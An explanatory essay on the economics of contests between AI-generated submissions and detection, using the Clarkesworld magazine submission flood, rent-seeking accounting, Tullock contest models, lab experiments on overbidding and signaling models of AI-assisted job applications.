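# How Much Value Is Burned in Contests Between AI Generation and Detection

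## What counts as value burned?

Many institutions have to sort what strangers send them. Email providers filter out spam, advertisers want to pay only for human viewers, universities want essays that students wrote themselves, and employers look for applicants who can do the job. For a long time, the effort of producing a passable fake kept the volume manageable. Generative AI, software that produces text, images or speech on request, has removed much of that effort, and many institutions have responded with AI tools of their own. Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race*, an essay from February 2026, describes the same pattern in courts, scientific journals and newspaper letters pages.

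Economists call this kind of rivalry a contest. The parties spend money and effort to win something of value, and they can't recover that spending, whoever wins. Measuring how much the two sides use up, and how much trouble they cause the honest people between them, requires a definition of waste, and the right definition isn't obvious.

### The Clarkesworld case

Clarkesworld is a science fiction magazine that takes stories from anyone. It paid 12 cents a word for stories of 1,000 to 22,000 words, or $120 to $2,640 per story, according to Willison (2023) in *20th February 2023*. The editors caught about ten plagiarists in a typical month, according to The Guardian's *Sci-fi publisher Clarkesworld halts pitches amid deluge of AI-generated stories* (2023). They issued 100 bans in January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT, and more than 500 in February. The magazine's editor, Clarke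 (2023), reported in *A Concerning Trend* that 38% of February's submissions had ended in a ban. On 20 February, more than 50 stories arrived before noon, and Clarke closed submissions until March.

The people who submitted machine-written stories were generators, meaning they produced material meant to pass a check. The word carries no blame, since a job applicant who has AI polish a truthful CV is also a generator. Clarke and the magazine's readers of unsolicited manuscripts were the detector, the side that spends resources to tell wanted material from unwanted. The prize is what a side gains by winning. For the submitters it was the fee, and for the magazine it was the loss it avoided by not buying a story its readers did not want. Bystanders are people who neither cheat nor check, and here they were mainly authors who had written their own stories and found the magazine closed to submissions.

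Clarke told Fortune (2023) that the submitters had "absolutely no hope of selling to us", and the magazine maintains that it has never published an AI-generated story. If so, Clarkesworld lost no money by buying such stories, but it still had to screen them. Post Alley's *The Big Sort* (2024) reports that AI generated about half of the 1,500 to 2,500 submissions the magazine received each month in 2024. A May 2025 post on the blog where Clarke published *2025 Clarkesworld Submission Stats* (2026) describes the screening process since the reopening. An automatic check moves suspicious stories into a separate queue, where Clarke reads every one personally and issues a ban only when certain. An honest story queued by mistake waits longer for an answer, from a few hours to a couple of weeks.

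Clarke turned down several ways of reducing the volume. Black Gate's *Flood of AI-Written Fiction Shuts Down Clarkesworld Submissions* (2023) reports that a submission fee would have driven away too many legitimate authors. Commercial detection software made mistakes in both directions and cost more than Clarke thought any short fiction magazine could afford. Clarke also expected some editors to retreat to authors they already knew, or to block whole regions, which would shut out new and international writers. Each of these measures would save the detector time but harm bystanders, so a count limited to the magazine's own budget can show an improvement where there is none.

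### Transfers and resource costs

A transfer moves money from one person to another without using it up. When a thief takes $100, the thief gains what the victim loses, so society's total wealth is unchanged. A resource cost uses something up, so it is no longer available for anything else. When Clarke spends an hour on fake stories, nobody can spend that hour on real ones.

In a 1967 paper on the welfare costs of tariffs, monopolies and theft, the American economist Gordon Tullock showed that the effort people put into getting a transfer is itself a cost to society. Economists had overlooked this effort when they reasoned that monopoly costs society very little because the monopolist's extra profit is a transfer from customers. Tullock (2003), in *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept*, gives the example of a firm that could earn a monopoly profit of $100 if it spent $99 on forcing out its rivals.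 The firm goes ahead, and its accounts show a profit of $1 after the $99 it spent on the fight.

Theft is the clearest example because both sides are easy to see. Thieves buy crowbars and spend time stealing, and owners buy locks. The stolen goods only change hands, so the waste is the crowbars, the time and the locks. Tullock recalls that a referee for the *American Economic Review* advised cutting the section on theft from his paper. Three journals rejected the paper before a fourth accepted it and added "Theft" to the title.

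Cowen and Tabarrok, in *The Opportunity Costs of Rent Seeking*, put the thief's side into one line. Let C be the value of the stolen goods and L the value of the time and tools the thief uses. The cost to society is the victim's loss, minus the thief's gain, plus the thief's resources:

Cost of theft = C − C + L = L

The owner's spending on locks adds to the waste. If anyone can become a thief and all thieves are equally good at it, people will take up stealing until it pays no better than honest work. The value of the stolen goods, L, then equals the thieves' costs, C, so an economist can infer those costs from L without measuring effort. This shortcut would help with AI fraud, where figures for losses are far easier to find than figures for effort, but it rests on strong assumptions. *The economic theory of rent seeking* (Tollison, 2012) illustrates the ideal case with ten rivals who each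 spend $10,000 in pursuit of $100,000, but describes it as more plausible that real rivals spend less in total than the prize is worth. How much less depends on the number of rivals and on how much extra effort improves a rival's odds of winning.

A transfer can itself destroy value. In *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation*, Posner (1974) gives the example of a thief who steals three radios and drops one while leaving. The value of the broken radio is lost to everyone. Posner also notes that stolen goods may be worth less to the thief than to the owner, and that difference is lost too. Cash and advertising money keep their full value when stolen, so losses are somewhat easier to account for in contests over AI-made material than in burglary.

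Economists disagree about whether buying a lock is wasteful. Tollison argues that in a world with thieves, a lock protects property and makes it more productive, so buying one is a sensible investment. On this view, a lock is wasteful only if some feasible change would free the locksmith for better work. The objection has merit. Tollison cites an estimate that put the combined cost of locks, insurance, police and the armed forces at almost half of US national product in 1985, which is a poor guide to how much any reform could save. Still, a lock uses up steel and labour whether or not it was wise to buy it. Detector spending therefore belongs in the count of resources burned, and how much of it could be avoided is a separate question that needs its own evidence.

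### The accounting

The full count has four costs and one deduction:

Net resource cost = generator spending + detector spending + bystander cost + cost of errors − useful by-products

Generator spending includes the generators' time as well as their software. Bystander cost covers the time, errors and inconvenience that fall on honest people, including false positives, where a check wrongly flags an honest person or honest work. The cost of errors then covers only the losses that wrong decisions cause the detector or the wider public, such as a good story that never reaches readers, so no mistake is counted twice. The value of by-products is subtracted at the end. Tollison gives the example of a lobbyist who buys an official dinner, where the meal's value to the official reduces the waste. In contests over AI-made text, the most likely by-product is help with writing. Schneier on Security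 notes that scientists who write in a second language used to pay for such help and can now get it from AI.

Few published figures come in this form. *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (Anderson, Barton and colleagues, 2012) has the most careful scheme for the costs of online crime, with four categories. Criminal revenue is the offenders' gross takings. Direct losses are the money, time and attention that victims lose. Indirect losses fall on society at large because the crime exists, for example when people stop trusting online banking. Defence costs are the costs of prevention, including the inconvenience it causes. To get a total for society, the paper adds defence costs to both kinds of loss and leaves out criminal revenue.

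That total measures the burden on law-abiding people, which a government might want to know. To measure waste, one has to subtract the stolen money and add the offenders' own effort.

| Item | Place in Anderson and colleagues' scheme | Place in a count of waste |
|---|---|---|
| Money taken from victims' accounts | Criminal revenue, and also direct losses | Left out, as a transfer |
| Victims' time spent restoring accounts | Direct losses | Bystander cost |
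| Attention lost to spam | Direct losses | Bystander cost |
| Services people avoid for lack of trust | Indirect losses | Bystander cost |
| Filters, fraud teams, police | Defence costs | Detector spending |
| An important message lost in the spam folder | Defence costs | Bystander cost |
| Offenders' labour, computing and hosting | Outside the total | Generator spending |

Direct losses include the stolen money, so that is where to subtract it. Subtracting all criminal revenue would remove too much, because some of it never came from victims. For example, when a customer knowingly buys knock-off pills from a spam advertisement, the price does not appear among anyone's losses. When a bank refunds a defrauded customer, the loss moves from the customer to the bank, so adding the refund to the theft would count the same money twice.

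The two approaches treat offenders' expenses differently. Anderson and colleagues observe that a criminal who rents a server at the market price contributes to the economy of the country where the server is located. A count of waste includes the rent as a cost, because the machines and labour it paid for could have been used for something else.

### Two ratios

Two ratios make contests of different sizes comparable. The dissipation ratio is the total both sides spend divided by the prize. The externality ratio is the cost generators impose on everyone else divided by the generators' revenue.

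Suppose an online shop refunds customers who send a photograph and a description of damaged goods, and fraudsters use AI to fake both. The shop would lose $100,000 a year if it paid every false claim, so that is the prize for both sides. The fraudsters spend $20,000 on software and time. The shop spends $50,000 on checks and stops three-quarters of the false claims by value, so the fraudsters collect $25,000. Honest customers lose $40,000 worth of time to extra forms and appeals. The shop scraps $5,000 worth of sound stock because of false defect reports. The checks also reveal a real packaging fault, which saves $5,000.

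The net resource cost is 20,000 + 50,000 + 40,000 + 5,000 − 5,000 = $110,000, and the stolen $25,000 is nowhere in it. The ratios are:

Dissipation ratio = (20,000 + 50,000) / 100,000 = 0.7

Externality ratio = (50,000 + 40,000 + 5,000 − 5,000) / 25,000 = 3.6

Counting the stolen money among the costs to others would give a ratio of 4.6. When all the revenue is stolen, counting it always adds exactly one to the ratio, which matters if the ratio is small but hardly at all if it is large.

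Changing one number at a time shows how differently the two behave.

| Change to the example | Dissipation ratio | Externality ratio | Net resource cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 3.6 | $110,000 |
| AI cuts the fraudsters' spending to $5,000 | 0.55 | 3.6 | $95,000 |
| Customers' lost time doubles to $80,000 | 0.70 | 5.2 | $150,000 |
| Checks at the same price stop 95% of false claims | 0.70 | 18 | $110,000 |

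The dissipation ratio measures how much of the stakes the two sides use up in fighting over them. It excludes losses to bystanders, so it stays the same even if customers lose twice as much time. The externality ratio measures how much other people lose for each dollar the generators earn, which a government wants to know when deciding how much to spend on catching them. Anderson and colleagues compare spammers to thieves who strip lead from a church roof, earning a little cash and leaving a repair bill of tens of thousands. But a high externality ratio can also result from a good defence. In the last row of the table, the ratio is five times as high as before because the fraudsters earn less, although nobody wastes more money. Similarly, one spam network earned only about $2.7 million in 2010, partly because spam prevention worked, while the world probably spent more than $1 billion on that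 prevention.

Clarkesworld is the extreme case. If its generators earned nothing, the externality ratio is undefined because its denominator is zero, although Clarke's hours were as real a loss as any in the table.

### How much of it is due to AI

AI caused only the difference between what a contest burns now and what the same contest would burn without cheap text generators. Clarkesworld in early 2023 comes close to a clean comparison, because the magazine, editor and rate of pay were the same a few weeks apart. The magazine usually had about ten plagiarism cases a month, and about 98% of February's bans were in excess of that. The earlier level was not quite stable, since Clarke had seen spammy submissions creep upward from the start of the pandemic, and plagiarism jumped again in late 2022, just before the chatbots drew attention.

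The comparison is harder for later years. Clarke counted 14,805 submissions in 2025, about 130 a month more than the year before. The number of stories that looked AI-assisted, but not clearly enough for a ban, also rose by about 130 a month, which suggests that other submissions hardly grew. The count omits stories that led to bans, so it understates the number of AI submissions. It may also overstate AI's part in the rest, since some of those authors would otherwise have sent in a weak story of their own that the editors would also have had to read. The prize has also changed. The Grinder, a listing of fiction markets, gives the magazine's rate as 14 cents a word, and Clarke noticed in 2023 that schemes promoting quick money from writing favoured magazines that paid well and never closed.

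## How much will the two sides spend, and what does cheaper AI change?

Adding both sides' budgets gives the cost of a contest, but predicting those budgets requires a model of how each side decides what to spend. Economists most often use one that Gordon Tullock published in 1980.

In a Tullock contest, effort works like buying tickets in a lottery. Suppose a generator puts x units of effort into fakes and a detector puts y units into checks. The generator's chance of winning is its share of all the tickets:

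p = x / (x + y)

With 30 units of faking against 70 units of checking, p is 0.3. Corchón points out in *The theory of contests* that p can also stand for a share of the prize. That reading suits an email provider, which receives millions of messages and lets some fraction of the bad ones through.

The generator pays c1 for each unit of faking, and the detector pays c2 for each unit of checking. Cheaper AI lowers one or both of these costs. The generator's prize is V1 and the detector's is V2. The prizes are equal when a fraudster collects a false refund, but they differ when a break-in earns a hacker $10 and leaves a company with $100 of repairs.

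### Solving the contest

Each side wants the largest expected profit, which is its prize times its chance of winning, minus its costs:

Generator: V1 · x/(x + y) − c1 · x

Detector: V2 · y/(x + y) − c2 · y

A side keeps adding effort until one more unit brings in exactly what it costs. Calculus gives the gain from that last unit, so two conditions must hold:

V1 · y/(x + y)² = c1

V2 · x/(x + y)² = c2

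Now multiply the generator's condition by x and the detector's by y. On the right, each side's unit cost becomes its total spending. On the left, each prize now stands next to x/(x + y) times y/(x + y), which is p(1 − p):

Generator's spending = V1 · p(1 − p)

Detector's spending = V2 · p(1 − p)

Dividing one condition by the other gives the generator's chance of winning:

p = (V1/c1) / (V1/c1 + V2/c2)

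Corchón proves that only one pair of efforts meets both conditions. Economists call this pair a Nash equilibrium because neither side gains by changing only its own spending.

The product p(1 − p) is largest when the contest is even, where it equals a quarter. Each side therefore spends at most a quarter of its own prize, and two sides with equal prizes together spend at most half the value of one prize. The ratio of the two budgets equals the ratio of the two prizes, whatever the unit costs. A company that stands to lose ten times what a hacker stands to gain will spend ten times as much as the hacker, even if AI becomes cheaper for either of them.

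When the prizes are equal, the dissipation ratio is 2p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, so an observer who knows only p can estimate it. The online shop stops three-quarters of false claims on a prize of $100,000, so p is 0.25 and each side should spend $18,750, for a ratio of 0.375. The shop actually spent $50,000, which raised the ratio to 0.7. If the lottery formula describes its checks, it would have been better off checking less.

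### Cheaper for both sides, or for one

Suppose both prizes are 100 and both unit costs are 1. The contest is even, and each side spends 25 on 25 units of effort. If AI halves both unit costs, each side still spends 25 but now gets 50 units. The numbers of fakes and checks both double, but p stays at one half, so the same share of fakes gets through.

The outcome is different when AI helps only the generator. Keep the detector's unit cost at 1 and let the generator's fall.

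| Generator's unit cost | Generator's chance of winning | Units of faking | Units of checking | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | 4 | 16 | 32 |
| 1 | 50% | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| 0.25 | 80% | 64 | 16 | 32 |
| 0.01 | 99% | 98 | 1 | 2 |

When the generator's unit cost falls from 4 to 1, the contest becomes even and total spending rises by more than half. Each further fall makes the contest more lopsided and reduces spending because, beyond a certain point, the detector responds to more fakes with fewer checks. With these numbers, its most profitable response to x units of faking is 10√x − x units of checking. It makes 16 checks against 4 fakes and 25 against 25. Against 64 fakes it goes back to 16, because one more check hardly changes the odds when there are so many fakes, and against 100 it stops checking altogether.

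Spending is the same at unit costs of 4 and 0.25, so the dissipation ratio is 0.32 in both cases. But the detector's losses to fakes and spending on checks total 36 when fakes are expensive and 96 when they are cheap. The externality ratio falls from 0.8 to 0.2 because the generator's revenue quadruples while the detector spends the same. A low value for either ratio can mean that the detector has nearly lost.

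Better fakes have the same effect as cheaper ones. Corchón shows that an advantage in the odds can always be rewritten as an advantage in cost. If a new model makes each fake twice as convincing at the same price, the result is the same as if the generator's unit cost had halved. More accurate detection software likewise has the same effect as a cut in the detector's unit cost.

Total spending peaks where V1/c1 equals V2/c2, which happens at equal unit costs only if the prizes are equal. Suppose the generator stands to gain 10, the detector stands to lose 100, and the detector's unit cost is 1. Total spending is about 9 when the generator's unit cost is also 1. It rises to 27.5 as that cost falls to 0.1, then drops as the cost falls further. When fakes earn little but do much harm, generators can therefore become much more efficient before the waste stops growing.

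These results assume that each side knows the other's costs. Economists have found that in some contests where costs are private, a small advantage for one side raises total spending instead of lowering it.

### Many generators after one prize

A contest between a fraudster and a shop has only two participants, but job applicants and authors selling stories also compete with their peers, and that rivalry can use up far more of the prize.

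Suppose n equal rivals each buy tickets at a unit cost of c, and all of them together buy X. For each rival, the gain from one more ticket is V times the tickets the others hold, divided by X². Setting this equal to c, and noting that the others hold a share (n − 1)/n of the tickets, gives

Total spending = c · X = V · (n − 1)/n

In a Tullock contest, two rivals together spend half the value of the prize, five spend 80% and a hundred spend 99%. Tollison's ten rivals for $100,000 would spend $9,000 each and gain $1,000 each on average. These totals do not depend on the unit cost of effort, so if AI makes an application cheaper for everyone, the applicants will send more of them, or more polished ones, and spend as much as before.

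When AI helps only some of the rivals, the others may drop out. Corchón gives the exact condition for a rival to stay in. If two applicants use AI at a unit cost of 1 and a third writes by hand, the third gives up when a unit of equally persuasive writing costs them 2 or more. Against ten AI users, an applicant writing by hand gives up when their unit cost is about 11% higher. The result depends on the reader being unable to tell the two kinds of writing apart, or not caring.

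The number of rivals is itself a choice. Let F be the fixed cost of taking part, such as an account, some evenings of learning, or the pay a person could have earned elsewhere. Each of n rivals expects to win V/n and spends V(n − 1)/n² on tickets, which leaves V/n² to cover the fixed cost. New rivals join as long as this exceeds F, so entry stops when

n = √(V/F)

With a prize V of 100 and a fixed cost F of 4 per rival, n = 5 rivals enter. They spend 80 on effort and 20 on fixed costs, which uses up the whole prize. This happens for any value of F, because total fixed costs always equal V/n, the part of the prize that rivals don't spend on effort. Strictly, n has to be a whole number, so a little profit may remain.

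AI tools lower F as well, since a newcomer no longer needs to write fluent English or know how to code. If F falls from 4 to 1, ten rivals enter instead of five, and they spend 90 on effort and 10 on fixed costs. The waste among the generators is still 100. But an editor or recruiter who reads every entry has twice as many to read, and the formula leaves out that extra work.

### How decisive is effort?

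In the lottery, someone who spends twice as much as a rival still loses one time in three. Real checks can be more or less forgiving, and Tullock captured this with an exponent, r:

p = x^r / (x^r + y^r)

Chowdhury, Kovenock and Mukherjee (2024), in *Experimental Research on Contests*, describe r as a measure of noise, where a higher r means less noise. At r = 0, the outcome is random and effort is useless. Someone who spends twice as much as a rival wins 59% of the time at r = 0.5, 67% at r = 1, 80% at r = 2 and almost always at r = 10.

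As long as both sides find it worthwhile to compete at a steady level, each spends r · V · p(1 − p). Two equal rivals together spend half the prize at r = 1 and all of it at r = 2. Above r = 2, the formula gives a total larger than the prize, which some early writers took as a prediction of overspending. That total can't be an equilibrium, because a rival who expects to lose money can avoid the loss by not competing.

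The exponent r also affects entry. *Free entry and efficient rent seeking* corrects an earlier argument, by Corcoran, that rivals with no fixed costs will enter until profits are zero. The argument holds only if r is between 1 and 2. At r = 1.5, three rivals together spend the full value of the prize. At r = 1, each new rival lowers profits, but never to zero.

As r grows without limit, the contest becomes an all-pay auction, in which the higher bidder always wins and both sides pay their bids. With a prize of 100 and equal costs, neither side can settle on a fixed bid. A bid of 40 loses to 41, but if one side bids 100, the other does better to bid nothing, and then a bid of 1 would have been enough to win. In equilibrium, each side bids a random amount between 0 and 100. They spend an average of 50 each, which together equals the prize, though total spending in a single round can range from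 almost nothing to nearly 200.

Unequal costs reduce total spending in an all-pay auction. If faking costs 4 per unit and checking costs 1, the generator never profits from buying more than 25 units, so the detector never needs more than 25 either. The generator spends nothing three-quarters of the time, and average total spending falls from 100 with equal costs to 25. The table gives total spending for three kinds of contest, with the generator's chance of winning in brackets.

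| Generator's unit cost | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | All-pay auction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 22 (33%) | 32 (20%) | 25 (13%) |
| 1 | 25 (50%) | 50 (50%) | 100 (50%) |
| 0.25 | 22 (67%) | 32 (80%) | 25 (88%) |

A tired reader skimming a pile of applications probably belongs near the left-hand column. Software that scores every application and passes on only the best belongs closer to the right. If AI makes checking more consistent, it will raise r, and a cost change on one side will change total spending much more than it would under the lottery formula.

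Contests with several rounds use up less of the prize. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) proves that they never use up all of it, because a side that falls behind early becomes discouraged. The limit on spending depends on the fewest rounds in which a side can win, and approaches the full prize only as that number becomes very large.

### What people do in laboratories

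Outside a laboratory, economists can usually see who won a contest but not how hard anyone tried. In an experiment, they give volunteers some money, let them spend it competing for a prize and record every bid. Millner and Pratt ran the first experiment on a lottery contest in 1989, in which pairs competed for $8. In equilibrium each person would spend $2, but the volunteers spent significantly more.

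*Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013) reviewed 30 studies of lottery contests, and 28 of them found significant overspending. Median spending was 72% above the equilibrium, and the 28 studies ranged from 10% to 256% above it. In a two-player contest, spending 72% above the equilibrium would use up 86% of the prize instead of 50%. In several studies, participants lost money on average.

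Overspending grows with the number of rivals. Sheremeta cites an experiment by Lim and colleagues in which groups of two spent 30% more than the equilibrium, groups of four 61% more and groups of nine 230% more. Equilibrium spending also rises with group size, so these groups spent about 65%, 121% and 293% of the prize. If job applicants or spammers behave in the same way, they waste more than the equilibrium predicts.

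One explanation for overspending is error. People who bid at random between zero and their whole budget will overspend on average if the budget is large enough. Sheremeta tested this with groups of four competing for a prize of 120, where the equilibrium bid is 22.5 each. Volunteers with a budget of 60 bid 29.3 on average, and those with 40 bid 21.0, close to the averages of 30 and 20 that random bidding would produce. The two studies that found no overspending both capped bids well below the prize.

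Some people overbid because they like to win. When Sheremeta offered volunteers a prize worth nothing, more than 40% still paid for a chance to win it, and those who bid more for it also tended to bid more for the real prize. Misjudging a rival can't explain overbidding, because in an even contest the best response to a rival who bids above or below the equilibrium is to bid less than the equilibrium.

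Chowdhury and colleagues report that overspending is common in lottery contests and in all-pay auctions with more than two bidders, but does not reliably appear in all-pay auctions with two. They also describe a "discouragement effect" in unequal contests, in which weaker players cut their effort and stronger players then relax as well. This supports the drop in spending that the formula gives for lopsided contests, although the weaker players react more strongly.

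Experience probably reduces overspending. Chowdhury and Marini (2024), in *Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments*, reanalyzed the same 30 studies and found that people overspend more when they play once than when they play repeatedly. Two earlier analyses had found no such difference, and the new result depends on adjusting for cultural differences between countries. All the one-off games took place in the United States, and all 30 studies in five Western countries. Still, the pattern makes sense, because professional spammers and fraud teams play the same game every day and see what works, while students and job applicants play rarely, often for high stakes. Chowdhury and colleagues note, however, that overspending did not shrink with practice in laboratory versions of a siege and a tug-of-war.

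It is unclear how AI agents would behave if companies let them set the budgets. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) covers 15 studies that compare language models with people in strategic games, none of which used a Tullock contest or an all-pay auction. In a game where players try to guess a fraction of the average guess, models came closer to the equilibrium than people did. If they did the same in contests, they would waste less than the volunteers in Sheremeta's review, but nobody has published a test of this.

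### Where the formula falls short

The formula assumes the prize is fixed and known, but in practice effort can change it. In Corchón's more general version, the prize can grow with the rivals' combined effort, as when better applications lead to a better hire. In that case, part of the spending isn't wasted. Too many fakes can also shrink the prize if advertisers or readers leave.

People may also value a prize at more than its monetary value. Dickson et al. (2022), in *Rent dissipation in simple Tullock contests*, show that measured spending can then exceed the prize even when everyone behaves sensibly. For example, a student who fears expulsion may put far more into passing a check than the grade on one essay seems to justify.

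The formula assumes that players know their odds. The people who flooded Clarkesworld with machine-written stories had no chance of a sale, so a rational generator would have stayed away. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (2025) cites experiments in which overconfident people tended to choose the more competitive settings. Schemes that promise quick money from AI writing probably appeal to such people, so the number of fakes may be a poor measure of how profitable faking is.

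In the formula, each side's unit cost stays the same however much the other side spends. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, drops this assumption and lets an attacker's AI degrade the defender's. Yao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Generative AI in Content Creation Competition*, also drop it, modeling human creators who compete for an audience with an AI that improves as people produce more work for it to learn from. The contest still has a single stable outcome, provided that as material increases, the AI improves at least as fast as the audience grows. The formula also leaves out the value of what effort reveals about the person making it.

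The most serious omission is the loss to bystanders. In the even contest with prizes of 100, each side spends 25. If every unit of checking also takes 0.4 worth of honest people's time, they lose 10 and the total waste is 60. If AI then halves both sides' unit costs, each side still spends 25 but the number of checks doubles, so honest people lose 20 and the total waste rises to 70.

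## Can effort be wasted even when nobody is fooled?

In a Tullock contest, effort raises the chance of winning but reveals nothing about the person who made it. Many checks work only because effort does reveal something. A good application is easier to write for someone who understands the job, so an employer who reads one learns something about the applicant. In 1973, the economist Michael Spence modelled a job market in which workers know their own ability and employers don't. More able workers find education easier, so they get more of it, and employers pay educated workers more even if the education taught them nothing useful. In that case, the effort put into education is wasted even though employers judge everyone correctly.

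Economists call this kind of effort a signal. *Undermining Mental Proof* (2024) explains that a signal separates people who have a quality from people who fake it only if sending it leaves those who have the quality better off overall and the fakers worse off.

### The price of proof

Suppose an employer's recognition is worth 100 to an applicant, who can earn it by sending written work that has no other use. The time and effort of writing each unit amount to a loss of 4 for a less able applicant and 2 for an able one. If the employer accepted 20 units as proof of ability, a less able applicant would lose 80 to gain 100, so everyone would send 20 units and the proof would be worthless. At 25 units, less able applicants would lose as much as they gained by imitating the able. The able therefore send 25 units, lose 50 in time and effort, and come out 50 ahead, while the less able send nothing.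 Economists call this the Riley outcome, after John Riley, who analysed such markets in 1979. It lets the able set themselves apart with the least effort.

Now suppose AI cuts the cost of a unit to 1 for the less able and 0.8 for the able. An imitator can now produce 25 units for 25, so the able have to send 100 units and spend 80. They waste 60% more than before even though each unit costs them 60% less, and the employer learns no more than it did before.

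An able applicant must send 100/c units, where c is the less able applicant's unit cost. The able applicant therefore spends 100 times the ratio of their own unit cost to c. That amount depends on the relative costs of the two groups, not on how much writing costs overall.

| Unit cost, less able | Unit cost, able | Units the able must send | Spending by each able applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 25 | 50 |
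| 2 | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 100 | 80 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 50 | 25 |

Frankel and Kartik (2026), in *How Wasteful is Signaling?*, prove a general version in which ability varies continuously:

Share of the reward burned = β / (β + σ)

Here β is the percentage by which the reward rises when an applicant appears 1% more able, and σ is the percentage by which the effort needed for a given piece of work falls when the applicant actually is 1% more able. If both are 1, applicants at every level spend effort worth half their reward. If AI narrows the difference in effort between more and less able applicants so that σ falls to 0.25, they spend effort worth 80% of it. The difficulty of the task does not appear in the formula, so an employer who sets a harder test gets less work from each applicant, but applicants still waste the same share of their reward.

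When applicants compete for a single place, each additional rival raises β. In the simplest case, N applicants together burn (N − 1)/N of the prize, the same share as N equal rivals in a Tullock contest. For five applicants that share is 80%, and it rises to 94% if σ falls to 0.25.

These results leave out useful by-products, such as anything the applicant learns by writing.

### When the signal dies

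Able applicants could also stop trying to prove themselves. In what economists call pooling, everyone submits the same thing and the employer treats each applicant as average. If half the applicants are able, each gets an assessment worth 50. An able applicant who writes by hand does equally well by pooling or by proving their ability, but one who has to spend 80 on AI-assisted proof keeps only 20. With AI, able applicants prefer pooling whenever they make up more than a fifth of all applicants.

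Among 100 applicants, half of them able, AI-assisted proof burns 4,000 and pooling burns nothing, but under pooling the employer no longer knows whom to hire, train or promote. Frankel and Kartik compare the two losses in a market where firms invest more in workers they believe to be able. When β is 2, proof is worthwhile only if the standard deviation of ability divided by its mean exceeds √(2/σ). This threshold is 1 when σ is 2, and 2 when σ is 0.5. By narrowing the cost difference, AI can make accurate sorting wasteful overall even where it still works.

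A signal can also lose most, but not all, of its influence. *Generative AI as Economic Agents* (2024) describes a professor who recommends students to an employer. When AI cuts the effort of writing a strong letter from 4 units to 1, the employer acts on letters one time in six instead of two times in three. A strong student's chance of being hired falls from a third to a twelfth, and the professor is worse off too. The professor would benefit from promising not to use AI, but can't make the promise believable.

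In the textbook model, pooling breaks down easily. An able applicant can always do a little more work, which is easier for them than for an imitator, and a reasonable employer will infer that they are able. AI can stop able applicants from setting themselves apart this way, depending on who sells it and at what price.

### The seller of assistance

*The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) adds a company that designs and prices the AI. Applicants have high or low ability, and the employer sees what they submit but not how they made it. Applicants can offer artifacts that AI can help produce, such as cover letters, and hard evidence that AI can't easily supply, such as a supervised work trial. The employer's capacity to run trials limits how much hard evidence each applicant can give.

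Able applicants have a larger cost advantage in hard evidence than in writing, so they use it first. Suppose a trial costs an able applicant a fifth of what it costs a less able one. A trial that costs the less able 60 then costs the able 12. Writing has to make up the other 40, which takes 40 units at 0.8 each, or 32. The able spend a total of 44 instead of 80. If the trial costs the less able 100, the letter is unnecessary and the able spend 20. These totals exclude the employer's cost of running the trial.

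In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) observed a similar shift. After a tool began writing cover letters for some workers, past work experience appeared to take over part of the letters' role.

Vaccari's AI provider charges a membership fee and a price per unit of use. To apply the formulas to the worked example, we split the AI cost of 1 for less able applicants into 0.3 for computing and 0.7 for editing effort, and the cost of 0.8 for able applicants into 0.3 and 0.5. Half the applicants are able, and there is no trial. The table leaves out the cost of developing the AI.

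| Market | Units per able applicant | Resources burned | Provider's profit | Kept by the applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 25 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| One AI provider | 45 | 36 | 55 | 9 |
| Several identical providers | 100 | 80 | 0 | 20 |

A sole provider raises its price until the able barely prefer AI to writing by hand. That price also makes imitation expensive, so 45 units are enough to prove ability. The provider's profit is a transfer, and the market burns less than it would without AI. Competition pushes the price down to the cost of computing, which makes imitation cheap, so proving ability takes 100 units. Vaccari proves that whenever a sole provider's best offer lets the able prove their ability, competition with the same technology burns more.

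A sole provider can profit whether or not its product reduces waste. If computing cost 0.7 per unit instead of 0.3, the provider would still earn 36 from each able applicant, but that applicant would waste about 55, more than by hand.

The provider also gains from helping people who buy nothing from it. In the one-provider market, the less able don't subscribe, but the able must write enough to deter them. If the less able's editing effort falls from 0.7 to 0.6, the able need 48 units instead of 45, and the provider's profit per able applicant rises from 55 to 57. In an example with two rival providers, Vaccari shows that one can profit by improving its product for both groups, which raises resource use by about 9%, including the cost of the improvement. The employer learns nothing new, although resource use is still lower than if everyone wrote by hand.

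### Selling to the less able

When few applicants are able, the provider may earn more by making it impossible to tell applicants apart. Suppose one applicant in five is able, so the average assessment is worth 20. The provider charges a fee of 10 plus 1.3 per unit. Everyone submits 5 units, the less able with AI and the able by hand. Per 100 applicants, the provider earns 1,200 from the less able, compared with about 1,090 if it sold to the able and let them prove their ability.

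Able applicants can't set themselves apart by writing a little more, because an extra unit costs a less able subscriber 1.3 in fees and 0.7 in editing, which equals the 2 that an able applicant spends writing it by hand. The able regain a cost advantage only above 50 units, by which point they have spent 100 to gain 100. How the fee is charged matters as much as its size. A flat fee of 16.5 with no charge per unit would cost the less able the same for 5 units, but the able would then find it worthwhile to subscribe and write more than everyone else, which would break up the pool.

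This pool burns 600 per 100 applicants, compared with 1,000 if able applicants proved their ability by hand, but the employer learns nothing. Vaccari counts payments to the provider as transfers and concludes that AI raises welfare when the resources it saves exceed its development cost plus the harm from misjudging applicants. AI can therefore raise welfare even when it leads to pooling, and can fail to raise it even when applicants are sorted perfectly.

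### Why more testing can teach an employer less

Vaccari constructs a case in which an employer learns less when it can run longer trials. The able are 95% of applicants, and recognition is worth 100. With no trial available, the provider improves its product for the able, they buy it, and their letters prove their ability. If a rule requires the employer to offer a trial that costs a less able applicant 90, the able need AI only for the remaining 10, which is too small a market to justify improving the product for them. The provider switches to the less able, who sit the trial and use AI for the letter because an average assessment is worth 95 to them. Everyone then submits the same evidence, so the employer learns nothing about any individual applicant.

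Vaccari proves that such cases exist but does not show that they are common. The result also depends on someone imposing the trial, because an employer who foresaw the outcome would not pay for it. The result no longer holds once the trial costs the less able the full 100, because hard evidence alone then proves ability.

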